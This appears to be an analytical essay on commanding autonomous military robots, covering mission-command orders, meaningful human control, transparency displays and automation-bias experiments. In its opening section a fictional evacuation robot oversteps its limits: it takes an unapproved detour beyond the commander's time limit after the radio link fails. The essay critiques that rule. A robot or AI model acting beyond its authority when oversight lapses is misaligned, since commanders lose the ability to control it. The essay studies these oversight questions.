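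Hepworth and colleagues base their revision largely on a fictional mission. They gave the robot in it the abilities in question, so the mission cannot show that a real robot would have them. It is more useful as a test of how to write an order.

### A casualty evacuation with numbers

In the story, an attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of immediate surgery. Enemy air defenses rule out air evacuation, so the commander turns to an unmanned ground vehicle, which proposes three routes to the hospital. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy would probably see the vehicle and might fire on the rest of the unit. The second follows a partly hidden track under trees, with a moderate risk of detection, but debris may block it. The third is the best hidden, but it is steep, narrow and slow, and the vehicle could drain its battery.

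The commander chooses the track under the trees and tells the robot to put concealment ahead of speed. The robot must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the expected travel time, the robot must "notify me with a recommendation." The robot then gives a *back brief*, repeating the mission, the route and the main limits to the commander.

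On the way, the dry ground throws up more dust than expected. The robot slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey, and reports the change. The commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and going around it will add 7%. The robot sends a message saying that it needs to take the detour, that this increases the risk of a mechanical problem, and that the casualty is stable. The message does not get through. The robot sends a second message saying that it is going ahead, and sets off. The commander receives the news and approves while the robot is still on the detour, and the robot reaches the hospital.

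For a journey that should take an hour, the commander's 5% limit allows a delay of three minutes. The slowdown adds between 1.2 and 1.8 minutes and the detour adds 4.2, so the detour alone exceeds the limit by 1.2 minutes. Hepworth and colleagues do not specify whether the 7% delay includes the earlier slowdown. If it doesn't, the total delay is 9–10%, or up to twice the limit. The order is also unclear about whether the slowdown counts toward the limit. Read literally, the 5% applies only to changes of route, so the slowdown would not count.

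### Initiative or excess of authority

Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as disciplined initiative, much as they would expect from a human subordinate. The commander wanted the robot to save the soldier's life, stay hidden and avoid delay, and the detour served all three aims better than waiting beside a tree while its radio was dead. Under the order, the robot also only had to notify the commander, and it tried to. The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, a commercial guide to US Army doctrine, lists a route that becomes impassable among the surprises that subordinates should respond to on their own.

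Part of the case that the robot exceeded its authority comes from the same paper, in which Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as beyond the commander's limit and "originally unapproved." A commander who asks for a recommendation normally means to make the decision. The later approval shows that the commander liked the choice, but not that the robot had the authority to make it when it set off. If the detour had led into an ambush, the same decision would have looked like disobedience. The commander might also have given the mechanical risk more weight than the robot did, because a broken vehicle cannot collect the next casualty.

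The disagreement is over whether "notify me" means "tell me" or "ask me," which the order does not make clear. This detour is easy to excuse, but the rule behind it is harder to defend, since it let the robot relax a limit because the link had failed. A soldier who does that once is judging one situation, but a robot programmed to do it will do so whenever it loses contact, so an enemy could free it from its commander's limits by jamming the radio. Commanders may sometimes want a robot to have more latitude when it is out of contact, but they should make that choice themselves, in advance.

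A better order would separate what the robot must report from what it must ask about, and would cover the case in which nobody answers. The figures in this example are invented:

| Situation | Radio working | No answer within one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Total delay up to 5%, for any reason | Continue and report | Continue, report when the link returns |
| Total delay of 5–10% | Ask and wait | Continue if the route is hidden, report when the link returns |
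| Total delay above 10% | Ask and wait | Go back to the last place with a signal and ask |
| Route enters a village closed by the brigade | Do not enter | Do not enter |

Under this order the robot could take the 7% detour on its own authority, even with the slowdown added, and would need no approval afterward. A commander more worried about losing the vehicle could instead tell the robot to turn back at 5%. A commander under fire has little time to dictate a table, but the robot's back brief could help. In the story the robot only repeats the limits, but it could also ask, "If I lose contact and need more than 5%, may I continue?"

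### When the limit is a legal one

The commander can relax the 5% limit before or during the trip, having set it. The brigade closed the village listed in the last row of the table, so the commander cannot open it, even by approving the trip afterward.

Nobody in the chain of command can relax a limit that comes from the law of armed conflict. Suppose the only way around the tree runs through a farmyard where children are playing, and the robot can stay within 5% only by crossing it at full speed. The duty of constant care forbids that, and a commander's approval, whether given beforehand or afterward, would not make it lawful. A commander who answered "detour approved" without checking further could add to their own legal exposure under command responsibility.

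The law may also require the robot to exceed the commander's time limit. If children are in its way, the robot has to slow down, wait or find another route, even if the delay reaches 20%. The duty to take all possible measures to collect the wounded soldier does not permit running over children. An order should therefore never require the robot to meet a time limit regardless of the consequences.

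The robot in the story can relax some of its constraints when circumstances change. Its designers would have to prevent it from relaxing constraints that come from the law, for example by placing them in a separate component like Arkin's ethical governor. But the legal duty of constant care doesn't specify numbers, so somebody has to translate it into a rule such as "walking pace within 20 meters of people." That rule will sometimes be stricter than the law, and an officer with the right authority could then relax it without permitting anything illegal. The software should record each limit and who may change it.

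### Meaningful human control

Once the link had failed, the robot's programming and the order were the only things governing it. Many people think this is not enough, at least for weapons, and call for meaningful human control. The UN expert group now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control." Drawing on reviews by Merel Ekelhof and A. M. Eklund, Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that most definitions share:

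1. Operators have the training and the information to make sound decisions about the system and its surroundings.
2. A person can change the system's settings, switch it off or block a particular attack, and has time to understand the situation first.
3. The designers have tested the system enough to make it predictable and reliable.
4. People are accountable for it throughout its life, from design to retirement.

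The argument for this standard is that a person who is watching can respond to situations that limits set beforehand don't cover because nobody foresaw them. The person's presence is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, would require a person to decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

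*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if whatever produces it responds to reasons and belongs to that person. The paper extends the theory to machines through two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It would act differently if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

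The evacuation robot could fail in the same way. The commander may have set the 5% limit to get the soldier to surgery in time, or to get the vehicle back for another casualty, in which case a longer and rougher detour might defeat the purpose. A robot that would take the detour in both cases is not tracking the commander's reasons. This is a good argument for giving the reason for a limit along with the number, as mission command already recommends.

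*Tracing* requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who both understands what it can do and recognizes that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Nobody meets this condition if the programmers know a robot's weaknesses but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the robot. In the evacuation story, someone must have designed the robot to relax its limits in a dead zone. If the commander did not know this, responsibility for that choice should trace to the designers or to whoever certified the robot, provided one of them accepts it.

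Mark Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that commanders can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that procedures alone are enough. A general would have to assess, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it will be used, whether an enemy could hack it, and whether staff could switch it off quickly. A busy general may not know all this, even if officially required to.

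Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own account can be criticized as too permissive. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and the weapon does what the commander wants, both conditions for control are met. They accept this because they regard control as necessary for good conduct but not sufficient. They also leave open whose reasons count. In an evacuation, the medic might put speed first and the commander concealment, and no theory of control can determine which should take priority.

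### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful human command* is the proposal that people govern robots through intent and limits set in advance, without constant supervision. Devitt introduced the term, and Hepworth and colleagues connect it to mission command.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that a rule requiring continuous supervision creates a weakness, because an enemy who jams the link can stop the robot or make its use improper. They say the rule also loses the speed that armies want from autonomy and does not match how armies assign responsibility. A captain answers for a platoon that is out of sight because the captain gave the order, chose the people and set the limits. They would treat robots similarly, with a commander who keeps authority over the mission and machines that carry it out.

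Robots lack the training, culture and fear of punishment that soldiers share, but Hepworth and colleagues argue that designers can build comparable legal, ethical and military constraints into a robot, and that commanders can learn its limitations in realistic exercises. Commanders do not try to predict each action, which is acceptable only if every action the limits allow would be acceptable. A commander can often write such limits for a vehicle on an empty track, but it may be impossible to do so for a weapon in a town.

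Another objection concerns accountability, which Hepworth and colleagues assign partly to the whole unit. They also envisage robots that can split up their missions and pass parts to other robots, so a victim's family might struggle to find anyone who made the relevant decision. Hepworth and colleagues insist that the human commander remains accountable throughout. For that accountability to be meaningful, each robot would have to pass on its limits with the task and could not give another robot more latitude than it had received.

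Hepworth and colleagues also warn that people may misread robots. They imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software gives too much weight to a familiar radio beacon. The soldiers begin to treat it like a loyal dog. A commander who mistook its behavior for loyalty might give the vehicle more freedom than its performance justified.

The two camps disagree less than one would think from their slogans. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require such oversight. A well-written order to a well-understood robot could satisfy tracking and tracing as well as the requirements of mission command. The camps still disagree about whether someone must be able to step in after the robot has left, which Miller does not always require.

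The order can specify separately for each function what a robot may do when it loses its communications link. An evacuation robot may keep driving. An armed robot could lose its authority to attack people but keep its authority to drive home. An enemy could then stop the robot from attacking by jamming the link, and a commander would have to decide whether the protection for civilians justified losing the use of the weapon.

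### Directives agreed in advance

A commander under fire with a bleeding soldier would struggle to think through every way a radio might fail, so Devitt proposes doing that work before the deployment. In an *advance control directive*, a commander authorizes what a robot may do while nobody can intervene. Devitt models this document on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

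The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experts in simulation and operations. They would run the robot through simulated missions at a speed that people can follow. They might slow down the simulation of a cyber defense that acts in milliseconds and speed up that of an underwater patrol that lasts for weeks. They would use the results to set the robot's options, the conditions that trigger each one and the actions that follow.

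Devitt suggests nine kinds of content: the robot's capabilities and weaknesses; the terrain and weather it can handle; the missions it may carry out; the legal framework; the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk; who is responsible for which functions; safety procedures; what to do with a damaged robot; and the records it must keep. The entry on responsibility separates functions that the manufacturer designed from behavior that the commander authorized. With such an entry in the evacuation story, somebody would have had to accept responsibility by name for the rule about dead zones.

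Devitt argues that a commander who signs a directive after being given only partial information, to suit someone else's agenda, could not be morally responsible for the result. Similarly, in medicine, a directive carries more weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it repeatedly with experts. Devitt also worries that serious decisions could become a box-ticking ritual.

Devitt concedes that ample evidence shows medical care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and no conversation covers every combination of events. The reply is that a robot, unlike a person, can be confined to a few functions and will not reconsider the agreement. This solves only part of the problem. Care directives often fail because nobody foresaw the situation, and a machine that follows an outdated instruction makes that failure worse. The approach therefore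 best suits narrow tasks like those in Devitt's less controversial examples, such as searching tunnels for trapped miners.

The comparison is also imperfect because a patient decides about their own body, while a commander decides about other people. Devitt answers that commanders risk legal liability and *moral injury*, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they don't replace the consent of the people the robot may harm, so the authority for the directive has to come from the law and the chain of command.

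A directive would list many more options than an ordinary order and authorize a decision path for each. This is in tension with mission command, which leaves the method to the subordinate. The two could still be combined by putting the standing rules, including those for a lost link, in a directive for each type of robot. The commander would then have to specify only the route, the acceptable delay and anything unusual for each mission.

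### Deciding who decides, and when

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research organization, approach the same problem by considering when people should make decisions. People exercising *prior control* have time to think but less information about the situation than those exercising *real-time control*, who may have no time. Van Diggelen and colleagues advise making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late changes.

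They describe the possible arrangements as *team design patterns*, reusable diagrams that show which tasks belong to people, which belong to machines, and when a task passes from one to the other. Their example is a surveillance drone that comes across civilians. In one pattern, a person watches the flight, takes over when civilians appear, and decides whether a close look is worth the loss of the civilians' privacy. In another, the person instructs the drone before takeoff not to fly low over civilians, and the drone obeys. A further pattern combines a rule made beforehand with a human decision at the last moment.

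If the link fails, nobody can take over the drone under the first pattern, but a ban set before takeoff still holds. The combined pattern needs an extra instruction for when the last-minute decision never arrives, and the evacuation order didn't include one.

In all of these patterns, people make all moral decisions, and machines may only carry them out. Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as one that affects human values, which include safety and privacy. By that definition, the 7% detour was a moral decision because it affected a soldier's chance of survival, so the robot should not have made it. The robot could have driven the same route if the commander had approved such a detour in advance.

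The definition is very broad, because almost any choice on a battlefield affects someone's safety. Van Diggelen and colleagues also admit that the boundary between making a decision and carrying it out is unclear. A guided torpedo carries out a decision people made at launch, while an unmanned ship ordered to neutralize whatever it classifies as a threat has more room to interpret its orders.

A robot's autonomy could also be limited to its *moral operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which its behavior is morally acceptable. Crews use the automatic mode of Goalkeeper, a naval gun similar to the Phalanx, only in open water against fast incoming missiles. A force could similarly allow armed ground robots on open battlefields and ban them in towns. For some systems the domain may be empty, which amounts to a ban.

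The Dutch team tested an early concept with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in an apartment building. They worked with unarmed, dog-shaped robots that were sometimes out of sight and sometimes without a network connection. Several soldiers considered control important but did not want to have to approve many of the robots' actions. Some also felt less in control when they didn't know what an out-of-sight robot was doing. The team had not yet chosen any of the patterns, so the trial cannot show which one works best, but it led them to add requirements for less communication and for better awareness of each robot's location and activity. Rules set beforehand can help reduce communication, but soldiers still need information from the robot to know where it is.

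## What operators need to understand about a robot's rules

The soldiers in the Dutch trial wanted to know where their robots were and what the robots were doing. An operator who has to decide how much initiative to give a robot also needs to know about its rules. That can mean knowing that the robot has rules, what they require, how it is applying them now, or when they fail. An operator can know any one of these without the others, and each helps with a different decision.

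Suppose the patrol leader's supply robot has a coded constraint to protect civilians. The details in this table are invented:

| What the patrol leader knows | Example | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has rules | The data sheet lists "civilian protection" | Whether to consider this robot for a route near houses |
| What the rules require | Walking pace within 20 meters of a person, full stop within 3 meters | Whether to let it choose its route, and what to add to the order |
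| How it is applying them now | It has stopped at a gate because its software has classified a scarecrow as a person | Whether to wait, send it another way or drive it past by hand |
| When they fail | In tests after dark, its camera missed one in five people who were lying down | Whether to let it travel out of contact at night |

A leader who has read only the data sheet might assume that the robot will keep out of the farmyard. Reading the rule itself would show the leader that it only limits the robot's speed near people, so the order has to forbid the robot from entering the farmyard. The leader would still need test results to learn about the camera's weakness, and those results would not explain why the robot has stopped at this particular gate.

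Knowledge of failures carries the most legal weight, as in Miller's example of the robot that mistakes combine harvesters for tanks.

Operators also need to know in advance that a robot may refuse an order. A review by DST Group, the Australian defense department's research organization, describes a 2013 model by the psychologist Joseph Lyons. He proposes that if a robot might override a human instruction, the operator should know this and understand when and why it happens. Researchers separately use tests of value alignment to study whether the operator agrees with the robot's rules.

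### Calibrated trust

Operators need this knowledge to develop *calibrated trust*, which means relying on a machine as much as its performance in the current situation warrants. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms *misuse* for accepting a machine's wrong advice and *disuse* for rejecting its correct advice. An operator who lets the supply robot drive through a dark farmyard because it has never hit anyone is misusing it. Driving every meter by hand on an empty road, where the robot has a perfect record, is disuse.

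*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to misuse. *Algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is reliable, leads to disuse, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded their computers.

More trust is therefore not always better. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, describe calibration as expertise in predicting a machine's errors. By that standard, asking operators whether they trust a robot reveals little. Researchers can learn more by measuring the share of its good advice that operators accept and the share of its bad advice that they reject. An operator who accepts all of the advice scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

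### The transparency model

The most widely used guide to what a machine should tell its operator is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. It adapts an older theory in which people first perceive the things around them, then understand what these mean, and then predict what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) sets out three levels of information, illustrated here with invented messages from the supply robot:

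- **Level 1, what the robot is doing.** This covers its current state, goals and plan: "Taking the north track around the farm."
- **Level 2, why.** This covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account: "People within 20 meters of the south track."
- **Level 3, what it expects.** This covers the predicted result, the chance of success and any uncertainty: "Arriving six minutes late. The north track may be too soft."

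A display does not have to include every level. DST Group notes Chen's view that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected result. Leaving out the robot's reasons is risky when it is following a legal rule. The patrol leader would see a detour and a delay but would not learn that people near the track had caused them, and might order the robot back to the south track.

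The model mostly covers how a robot is currently applying its rules. Level 3 can include the likelihood of error, but only for errors that the designers know about or the software can detect. If the camera misses a person lying in the dark, the display will show an empty track.

The 2018 version of the model adds communication from the operator to the software. An operator who sees the software planning around an unimportant constraint can tell it to ignore that constraint. That makes sense for a fuel limit that no longer applies but not for a legal constraint, so the display would have to show which constraints the operator may lift.

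### Do explanations improve reliance?

Nearly all the experiments on this model have used students at a computer, and the explanations were about things like speed, fuel and fog. The results show how people use a machine's explanations in general, and apply only indirectly to legal rules.

In an early test, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated ground robot traveling with an infantry squad. One group saw only the robot's status, another saw its status and reasoning, and a third saw its status, reasoning and predictions. Disappointingly, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the situation or in their workload. Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw the reasoning without the predictions.

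In a later experiment with the same simulated robot, each participant saw all the displays in turn. Participants understood the robot's reasons better, and predicted its next state better, when the display included the robot's predictions. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement. Workload was the same with every display.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested reliance directly. Participants sent unmanned vehicles on missions, and a software agent recommended one of two plans each time. In every block of eight missions, the agent was wrong three times because it lacked outside information, such as a change in the commander's intent. These are the results, based on the figures in DST Group's review:

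| What the agent showed | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

At these rates, people would make about 5.5 correct decisions over eight missions with the plan alone and 6.9 with the fullest display. Reasons did the most to help people accept good advice, while information about uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad advice. Neither workload nor response time increased. In a follow-up with a slightly different display, people again did best with the most information but took longer to decide.

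More detail can also make operators perform worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour. The reason alone made people less likely to accept bad suggestions without checking. Adding the age of the report undid this benefit, apparently because participants could not tell whether an hour-old report of fog was still true. The groups that performed worse also reported slightly more trust in RoboLeader, so a commander who chose a display based on trust surveys would have chosen the wrong one.

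When Wright and colleagues repeated the experiment with information about both routes on the map, the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency. Participants could check the agent's suggestion themselves, and individual differences mattered more. Likewise, a patrol leader with a drone above the farm may need fewer explanations from the robot than one who can't see the farm.

### The newer and less encouraging evidence

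Later research supports Mercado's result for accepting good advice better than the result for rejecting bad advice. Tatasciore's group at the University of Western Australia uses a similar task, in which students choose between two unmanned vehicles with advice from a program that is right 75% or 80% of the time. In the 2025 paper's first experiment, with 73 students, fuller explanations raised acceptance of good advice from 88% to 92%. They did not improve rejection of bad advice, and they made students more inclined to agree with the program in general. A second experiment, with 88 students, showed a similar pattern for accepting and rejecting advice.

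Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, fuller explanations led to more accurate use of the advice, faster decisions, lower workload and higher trust. But accuracy improved because participants accepted good advice more often, and they did not get reliably better at rejecting bad advice. That may be a good result for a robot that handles supplies, but it is a poor one for a weapon, because the operator's main job may be to stop the rare unlawful attack.

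The results may differ from Mercado's because the errors were of a different kind. Mercado's agent was wrong because it lacked information the participants had been given, so they could see what was missing from its list of reasons. Tatasciore's program overlooked a factor on the map or miscalculated its effect, and the students could catch this only by checking its figures. If this explanation is right, operators will notice more easily that a robot lacks information about a change in the mission than that it has miscalculated a distance.

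*Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, a paper on measuring trust through brain activity, describes an experiment with a simulated drone swarm. Trust based on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on its transparency made them better at rejecting its errors. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* concludes that explanations should help without adding to workload if the display is well designed.

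Operators may not look at an explanation unless it is already on the screen. When students in Tatasciore's two experiments could choose whether to see a fuller explanation, they asked for it on only 39% of missions in one experiment and 43% in the other. In the first, they asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. Designers should therefore probably show a legal constraint automatically whenever it changes what the robot does.

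### What a label can do to trust

A maker could give operators much less than an explanation, such as a line in the manual saying that the robot "complies with the law of war." None of these experiments used a legal label, so the case against such labels is still untested.

An operator who reads the label learns that rules exist but not what they are, and may guess at their content. The same robot could be lawful to use in open desert and unlawful to use in a town, yet "complies" sounds like a property of the robot itself. The operator may also feel that the lawyers have already dealt with the matter and check less carefully. Their trust would then be less well calibrated, because it would rise without any improvement in their ability to predict the robot's errors.

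The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues gives some indirect support. About half of its 131 students saw a tag with each piece of advice, showing whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the tag showed lower confidence, they rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good. Overall, the tags did not improve their use of the advice. A short label can change how readily people agree with a machine without helping them tell when it is wrong.

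A label based on a proper legal review is real evidence, and an operator who ignored it would be making the error of disuse. A label could also include more detail, such as "Tested on roads in daylight; misses some people lying down after dark," which takes up little more space and shows the operator where to be careful.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best evidence on automation bias among future officers. Its experiment recorded how people responded to advice, whereas opinion surveys ask soldiers what they would delegate. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part. The paper compares them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

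Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, based on the taper of its wings, its wing tips and its tail. They then received advice and could keep or change their answer. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more, and the last five were harder than the first five.

The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described this adviser either as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. A random draw determined whether the advice was correct. In some rounds, there was no advice.

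| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to match wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

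The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the algorithm. The description of testing also influenced them, though it made almost no difference to the public. This result is the closest thing to a test of a label. The cadets' response was sensible in that a well-tested adviser should be more reliable in real life. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, yet a few words nearly doubled how often the cadets changed their minds.

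Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them accept good advice. The published counts make the 45% figure doubtful. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 of these rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right and had no reason to switch would then be counted as averse to the algorithm.

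The study's implications for training are uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better calibrated, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They did not train anyone or compare trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public's practice score was close to the 50% that guessing would produce, so the public had more reason to listen to an adviser. The gap between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which counts against the theory that lessons about AI made the difference. The three years between the surveys and the groups' different nationalities could also have contributed to the gap.

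The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore overstates the finding. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, was more careful in the article. He said that the study suggests such training could be effective and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now." A direct test would be to train a randomly chosen half of a unit and compare it with the other half.

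The experiment also measured only errors that people make by following bad advice. Automation bias can cause errors of omission too, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Someone who supervises a robot with a lot of initiative is probably more likely to make these errors, because the robot often acts without recommending anything first.

### Tool or teammate

A robot on patrol may have to judge people, a broader task than identifying aircraft from pictures. Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022), in *Trust in the Danger Zone*, studied how far people trust such judgments. In a simulation, 118 students played a soldier traveling ahead of a convoy with a robot partner. At each of 24 stops, they looked at a street scene, and the robot then reported whether the area was safe or threatening. It gave half the students physical reasons, such as traces of chemicals or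 the outline of a weapon, and the other half psychological ones, such as facial temperature as a sign of stress. The scenes ranged from well-kept streets to broken windows, fires and angry crowds.

The students trusted the robot more when its verdict matched the danger they could see. Lin and her co-authors liken this to Bayesian reasoning, in which people weigh new evidence against what they already have reason to believe. This is a reasonable way to judge an unfamiliar partner, but it also means that operators will doubt a robot most when it detects a danger they can't see, such as a bomb on a quiet street. The students never learned whether the robot had been right, so the study measured their trust without showing whether it matched the robot's reliability.

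The students' existing attitudes, including how they felt about robots in general, predicted their trust better when the robot gave psychological reasons than when it gave physical ones. Lin and colleagues think psychological reasons encouraged people to see the robot as a teammate, while physical reasons made it seem like an advanced tool. If the same holds for soldiers, how much an operator likes robots may affect their confidence in a rule about "hostile intent" more than their confidence in a rule about distance.

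Less is known about whether soldiers treat robots as comrades. The best-known evidence comes from a 2013 University of Washington study, for which Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military bomb disposal specialists. Some had named their robots, and some described anger or sadness when one was destroyed. They said these feelings did not affect their decisions, but people are poor judges of their own biases, so interviews cannot settle the matter. The robots were also remote-controlled, and soldiers might become more attached to a robot that acts on its own initiative.

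Hepworth and colleagues worry that soldiers may give too much freedom to a robot that seems loyal. Attachment could also lead a soldier to hold a robot back to keep it from harm. The force would then lose the closer look at a target that it could have got by risking the robot.

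## Experiments on whether shared values make people delegate to a machine

A medic's willingness to let a robot decide which casualty to collect first probably depends more on whether the robot would choose as the medic would than on how fond the medic is of it. *Value alignment* here means how closely a machine's choices match a particular person's priorities in hard decisions. If alignment makes people delegate, a force could get medics to hand over more decisions by tuning each machine to its user. Operators who know and share a robot's principles might also give it more initiative, though this follows less directly.

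DARPA's In the Moment program set out to test the first of these ideas. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes the program as covering decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists. The program began with triage, in which medics with too little time and equipment decide whom to treat first. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust narrowly, as a person's willingness to delegate such a decision to the machine. That willingness is closer to what a commander needs to know than a general feeling of confidence is.

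### Measuring how a medic decides

Since no answer is correct, researchers can't grade a medic's choices. They write scenarios in which each option expresses more or less of some *attribute*, a stable tendency in how a person decides, and infer the medic's attributes from the pattern of answers. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, use four attributes. The examples in this table are invented:

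| Attribute | What a high score means | Example of a high-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | Ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treats a bystander before the attacker |
| Affiliation focus | Puts patients from the medic's own unit first | Treats a platoon mate before a stranger |
| Personal safety | Puts the medic's own safety first | Waits for the shooting to stop |
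| Search or stay | Looks for more patients before finishing with the current one | Leaves a stable patient to check the next room |

A single answer is weak evidence of a medic's values, since a medic might treat a platoon mate first only because that patient is nearer. Written answers might also fail to predict what people do under pressure, so the researchers had medics perform triage in virtual reality too. McVay and colleagues report that the written assessment predicted the order in which people treated and evacuated patients and how they reacted to a threat, but give no effect sizes.

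DARPA's original plan also borrowed a method from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ, so engineers accept a computer's outline if it falls within the range that experts draw. Similarly, a triage machine could pass if its choices fell within the range of trusted medics' choices. Passing would show that the machine decides like some competent medic. A particular medic might still disagree with it, so the program also tunes machines to individuals.

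### Tuning a machine to one person

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) describe an early method in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. They wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, such as fairness, risk aversion and sticking to protocol. Their instructions to a language model defined one attribute and described how someone with a high or low level of it behaves. Changing the instructions lets the same model imitate a different medic without retraining.

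A language model's answers vary from run to run, and it may lean toward one option whatever the instructions. Hu and colleagues therefore ran each scenario ten times, five with instructions for a high level of the attribute and five for a low level. If the target was high, a choice made under the "high" instructions counted in favor of that option, and a choice made under the "low" instructions counted against it. Here is an invented case with high fairness as the target:

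| Option | Chosen in "high fairness" runs | Chosen in "low fairness" runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the badly wounded stranger | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Treat the platoon mate | 3 | 5 | −2 |

A simple majority vote over the "high fairness" runs would have selected the platoon mate, but the weighted vote selects the stranger because the model chose the stranger only when its instructions called for fairness.

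To score alignment, Hu and colleagues gave the machine 1 for each choice that matched the target level and 0 for each that did not. They averaged these marks within each attribute and then across attributes:

score = (1 / number of attributes) × the sum, over all attributes, of (matching choices / all choices on that attribute)

Each attribute counts equally, although one had 3 scenarios and another had 21. On a measure that combines high and low targets, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 44% without instructions, 75% with them and 84% with the weighted vote. The smaller Falcon model rose only from 41% to 42%. Both models are now very old. The score compares the machine's choices with labels that researchers attached to the options, so a high score does not prove that any real medic would recognize those choices as their own.

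Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a later method in which the language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, instead of choosing an option. Simple arithmetic then picks the option closest to the person's own scores. In an invented example, a medic scores 0.2 on affiliation and 0.7 on searching. The model rates staying with a wounded platoon mate at 0.6 on affiliation and 0.1 on searching, and leaving to look for others at 0.3 and 0.9. The straight-line distances from the medic's scores are 0.72 for staying and 0.22 for leaving, so the machine goes to look for others. An advantage of this method is that a medic who disagrees with the choice can see which rating produced it.

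### What military medics chose

DARPA's 2022 plan called for a blinded comparison of three decision-makers: a machine aligned to known attributes, a baseline machine with no knowledge of them, and a human triage professional. Other professionals would read the decisions without knowing who or what had made them, then choose which decision-maker they would delegate to. Blinding prevents them from rejecting a decision-maker just because it is a machine.

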